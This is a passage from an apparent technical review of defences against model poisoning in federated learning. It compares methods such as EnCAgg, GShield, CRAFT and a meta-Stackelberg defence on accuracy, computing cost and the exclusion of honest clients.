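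$$\min_{\kappa_1,\kappa_2}\ \text{accuracy}(\tilde{w} + \kappa_1 p_1 + \kappa_2 p_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \kappa_1 p_1 + \kappa_2 p_2 \rVert \le r.$$

Here $p_1$ lies along the honest update and $p_2$ is a random direction. The hostile clients then send updates that would move the average to the model they found. Keeping $r$ small helps the updates pass distance checks. TrapSetter reduced accuracy under Hybrid-R by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did when 30% to 50% of clients were hostile. The researchers assumed a worst case in which the attacker can access all clients' data. A larger reference dataset reduced the damage.

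### Training a defence against simulated attacks

A server can also train its defence in advance. Li and colleagues treat the contest between server and attacker as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The server commits to a policy that determines how to merge the updates in each round and how to clean the model afterwards, for instance by pruning parameters. The attacker chooses the most harmful response. The server trains its policy on many attacks because it does not know which ones it will face.

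Before real training begins, the server simulates the whole federation. It uses a generative model to expand a small sample of real data into enough examples for the simulated clients. In each simulation, it draws an attack type $\xi$, which specifies every hostile client's goal, method and settings. One type might combine clients that plant a backdoor with clients that reverse their updates. If the attack is unknown or adaptive, the simulated attacker uses reinforcement learning to find a strong strategy by trial and error.

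The server does not look for one policy that works reasonably well against everything. It looks for a starting point that it can quickly adapt to the attack it meets. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\phi_\xi$ for the attacker's strategy and $J$ for the server's reward, the aim is roughly

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[J\bigl(\theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi_\xi,\xi),\ \phi_\xi,\ \xi\bigr)\Bigr].$$

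The inner term adjusts the policy by a step of size $\beta$ in response to attack $\xi$, and the outer term measures how well the adjusted policy performs. Researchers call this *meta-learning* because the system learns how to learn. During real training, the server keeps adjusting the policy for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues report that the method worked well against mixed attacks, including model poisoning alongside backdoors. Manually combined defences did not work well, partly because they interfered with one another. The mixed attacks in this comparison followed fixed strategies, but other experiments covered unknown attacks and attackers who adapt. The defence failed when either of its two stages, the simulations or the later adjustments, was removed.

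The method still depends on how well the simulations resemble reality. Li and colleagues allow the real attack to differ from the simulated ones but assume it is similar to one of them. The attack types they define cover only what hostile clients send, so they would not include an attack that also blocks honest clients.

Adapting the policy also creates a privacy problem. The server can't measure the policy's reward directly because it has no access to clients' data, so it estimates the reward partly from examples it reconstructs from their updates. The researchers blur these examples to protect the clients. Secure aggregation would prevent the reconstruction, so this part of the defence wouldn't work with it.

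### EnCAgg and clients known to be honest

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, address a weakness of grouping methods: the server does not know which group is honest. Their defence requires at least two clients that the server knows to be honest, and it then works in four steps:

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most.
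2. It groups updates that lie close together. The distance between two of the known honest clients sets the limit for "close". The server keeps the group that contains these clients, or the nearest group if they are outliers, along with any isolated updates.
3. A small neural network generates artificial updates near the edge of the honest group.
4. The server groups everything again, discards the artificial updates and averages the real ones in the honest group.

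The artificial updates link honest clients with unusual data to the honest group. Suppose the group covers values from 0 to 2, the distance limit is 1, and an honest outlier lies at 3.5. An artificial update at 2.8 is close enough to both to connect them, while a hostile update at 6 remains isolated. But an attacker could also use a chain of hostile updates to connect to the group, so the server accepts only updates within three times the distance limit of a known honest client.

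On CIFAR-10 with up to 60% of clients hostile, EnCAgg kept accuracy above 80% under each of three attacks. FLTrust kept 79% under one of them but only about 20% under the other two. The hostile clients decided independently in each round whether to attack, so the number of poisoned updates varied. In each test, all attacking clients used the same attack, and no test included backdoors with triggers.

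Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how EnCAgg works. EnCAgg reduces each update to two numbers, so this attacker keeps the two numbers close to those of honest clients and alters the rest of the update. With 60% of clients hostile, accuracy was 94.7% under EnCAgg and at most 76.1% under the other defences. Plain averaging, which filters nothing, still reached 73.1%, so the attack may not have been very strong. The bridges seem to matter little, since removing them reduced performance by about 0.1 points in a news recommendation test with 10% of clients hostile.

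### GShield and an attack-free start

Instead of known honest clients, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, rely on a period without attackers. For the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server compares the directions of the clients' updates in the model's last layer and divides the clients into two groups. It treats the larger, denser group as normal and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of its similarity scores. Afterwards, it accepts client $i$ only if its score $c_i$ satisfies

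$$\frac{|c_i - \mu|}{s} \le z.$$

If the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation 0.05 and the limit $z = 2$, the server accepts a client with a score of 0.72 and rejects one with 0.60.

The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data, up to 25% of them hostile, and measured how often the model still recognised the class whose labels the attackers had flipped. The results varied greatly by dataset. On one network traffic dataset, with five attack-free rounds and 25% of clients hostile, the model recognised 77% of the attacked class under GShield and less than 1% under FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. On clothing images, with 15 attack-free rounds, the figures were 94.0% under GShield and 93.7% under FLAME.

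Sameera and colleagues tested only label flipping, not combined attacks or an attacker who knew the defence. Such an attacker could join at the start and distort the record of normal behaviour. The record could also become outdated, since honest updates change as the model improves. The method is therefore most plausible for a consortium that can start with a few trusted members and admit others later.

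### Compression as a source of evidence

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which discards some detail. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses this loss of detail to detect poisoning. A compressor preserves some patterns of numbers better than others, so a poisoned update that looks normal in length and direction may still compress differently from honest ones.

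In the CRAFT defence, the server decompresses the updates it receives, puts them on a common scale and compresses them again. It does this itself because hostile clients could report false measurements. It then records five properties: the relative error, the mean squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of values near zero, and how much smaller the update has become. Different attacks affect different properties. On CIFAR-10, the change in near-zero values accounted for 68% of the difference between honest updates and those from the A Little Is Enough attack, but only 7% for inner product manipulation, where the mean squared error contributed most.

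The server finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the clients' measurements. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s distance from the centre of this region, divided by the region's radius, the client receives the weight

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + (2d_i)^4}.$$

A client a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge gets a weight of 0.94, a client at the edge gets 0.06, and a client twice as far from the centre as the edge gets 0.004. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates. The weights limit the effect of suspicious clients, while the median limits the effect of extreme values from clients whose measurements look normal.

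Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT and other defences against six untargeted attacks on three datasets, with IID data and nine of 25 clients hostile. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 points of the best defence in the rest. Its strongest competitor, Divide and Conquer, must know how many clients are hostile, while CRAFT needs only an honest majority. As the data became less IID, the difference between honest and hostile measurements under one attack fell from 7.0 to 4.0, but the hostile clients' share of the total weight rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%.

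The tests of CRAFT used one attack at a time and did not include backdoors. In one test, the attacker knew the defence and simulated it to choose the strength of an inner product attack. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy more on clothing images, where the hostile clients' weight occasionally rose sharply. The attacker could adjust only the attack's strength, so a stronger test would let the attacker design an update that compresses like an honest one.

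SignGuard, an earlier defence, checks how many values in an update are positive or negative. *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaleSign, an attack that imitates these proportions and defeated SignGuard up to 98% of the time. The paper also proposes MSGuard, a defence that adds a check on direction and a search for unusual patterns across the updates. Under ScaleSign, MSGuard's accuracy was up to 42% higher than SignGuard's. Because ScaleSign was designed to defeat SignGuard and similar defences, this result does not show that MSGuard could resist an attack designed against all three of its checks.

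### Computing cost

Applying several checks takes longer, although the times are short in small experiments. The table gives the server's processing time for one round. The hardware and models differed, so the times are comparable only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Simpler method | Defence with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Krum: 0.30 s | Hybrid-R: 1.33 s; Hybrid-NR: 1.57 s |
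| Sameera and colleagues, clothing images | Median: 0.02 s; Krum: 0.71 s | GShield: 0.36 s; FLAME: 1.86 s |
| Shome and Eiers, CIFAR-10 | Averaging: 0.40 s | CRAFT: 1.35 s |

Yue and colleagues ran the rules in their hybrids one after another, so running them in parallel would save time. GShield was faster than Krum, perhaps because it compares only the last layer of each update. Recompressing the updates took up almost all of CRAFT's extra time.

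These experiments had 25 to 50 clients, and some methods would become much slower with more. FLAME, DeepSight and Krum compare every pair of updates, so 25 clients require 300 comparisons and 5,000 require about 12.5 million. The meta-Stackelberg defence does most of its computation before training begins. In its theoretical analysis, halving the permitted error requires four times as many steps and 16 times as many simulated samples per step, or 64 times as many samples in total.

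### Wrongly excluded honest clients

Few of these studies report how many honest clients a defence excludes, but the accuracy lost when nobody attacks is a rough substitute. In the EnCAgg paper's test on CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 82.0%, EnCAgg 81.6%, FLTrust 80.6%, Krum 73.5% and the median 62.1%. Krum probably loses accuracy largely because it ignores all updates but one. The median uses every client's values but loses accuracy because it does not average them.

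Average accuracy can also hide the loss of clients with rare data, and some designs exclude honest clients or give them little weight even when there is no attack. GShield assumes that every client is honest during its attack-free rounds, yet it divides them into two groups and discards the smaller or less dense one. In CRAFT, the region that determines the weights contains 13 of 25 clients, and with the default settings the other 12 each receive a weight of at most 0.06. Shome and Eiers found that CRAFT was still about as accurate as plain averaging with IID data and no attack, because clients with similar data can replace one another. With non-IID data, those 12 clients may hold information that no other client has.
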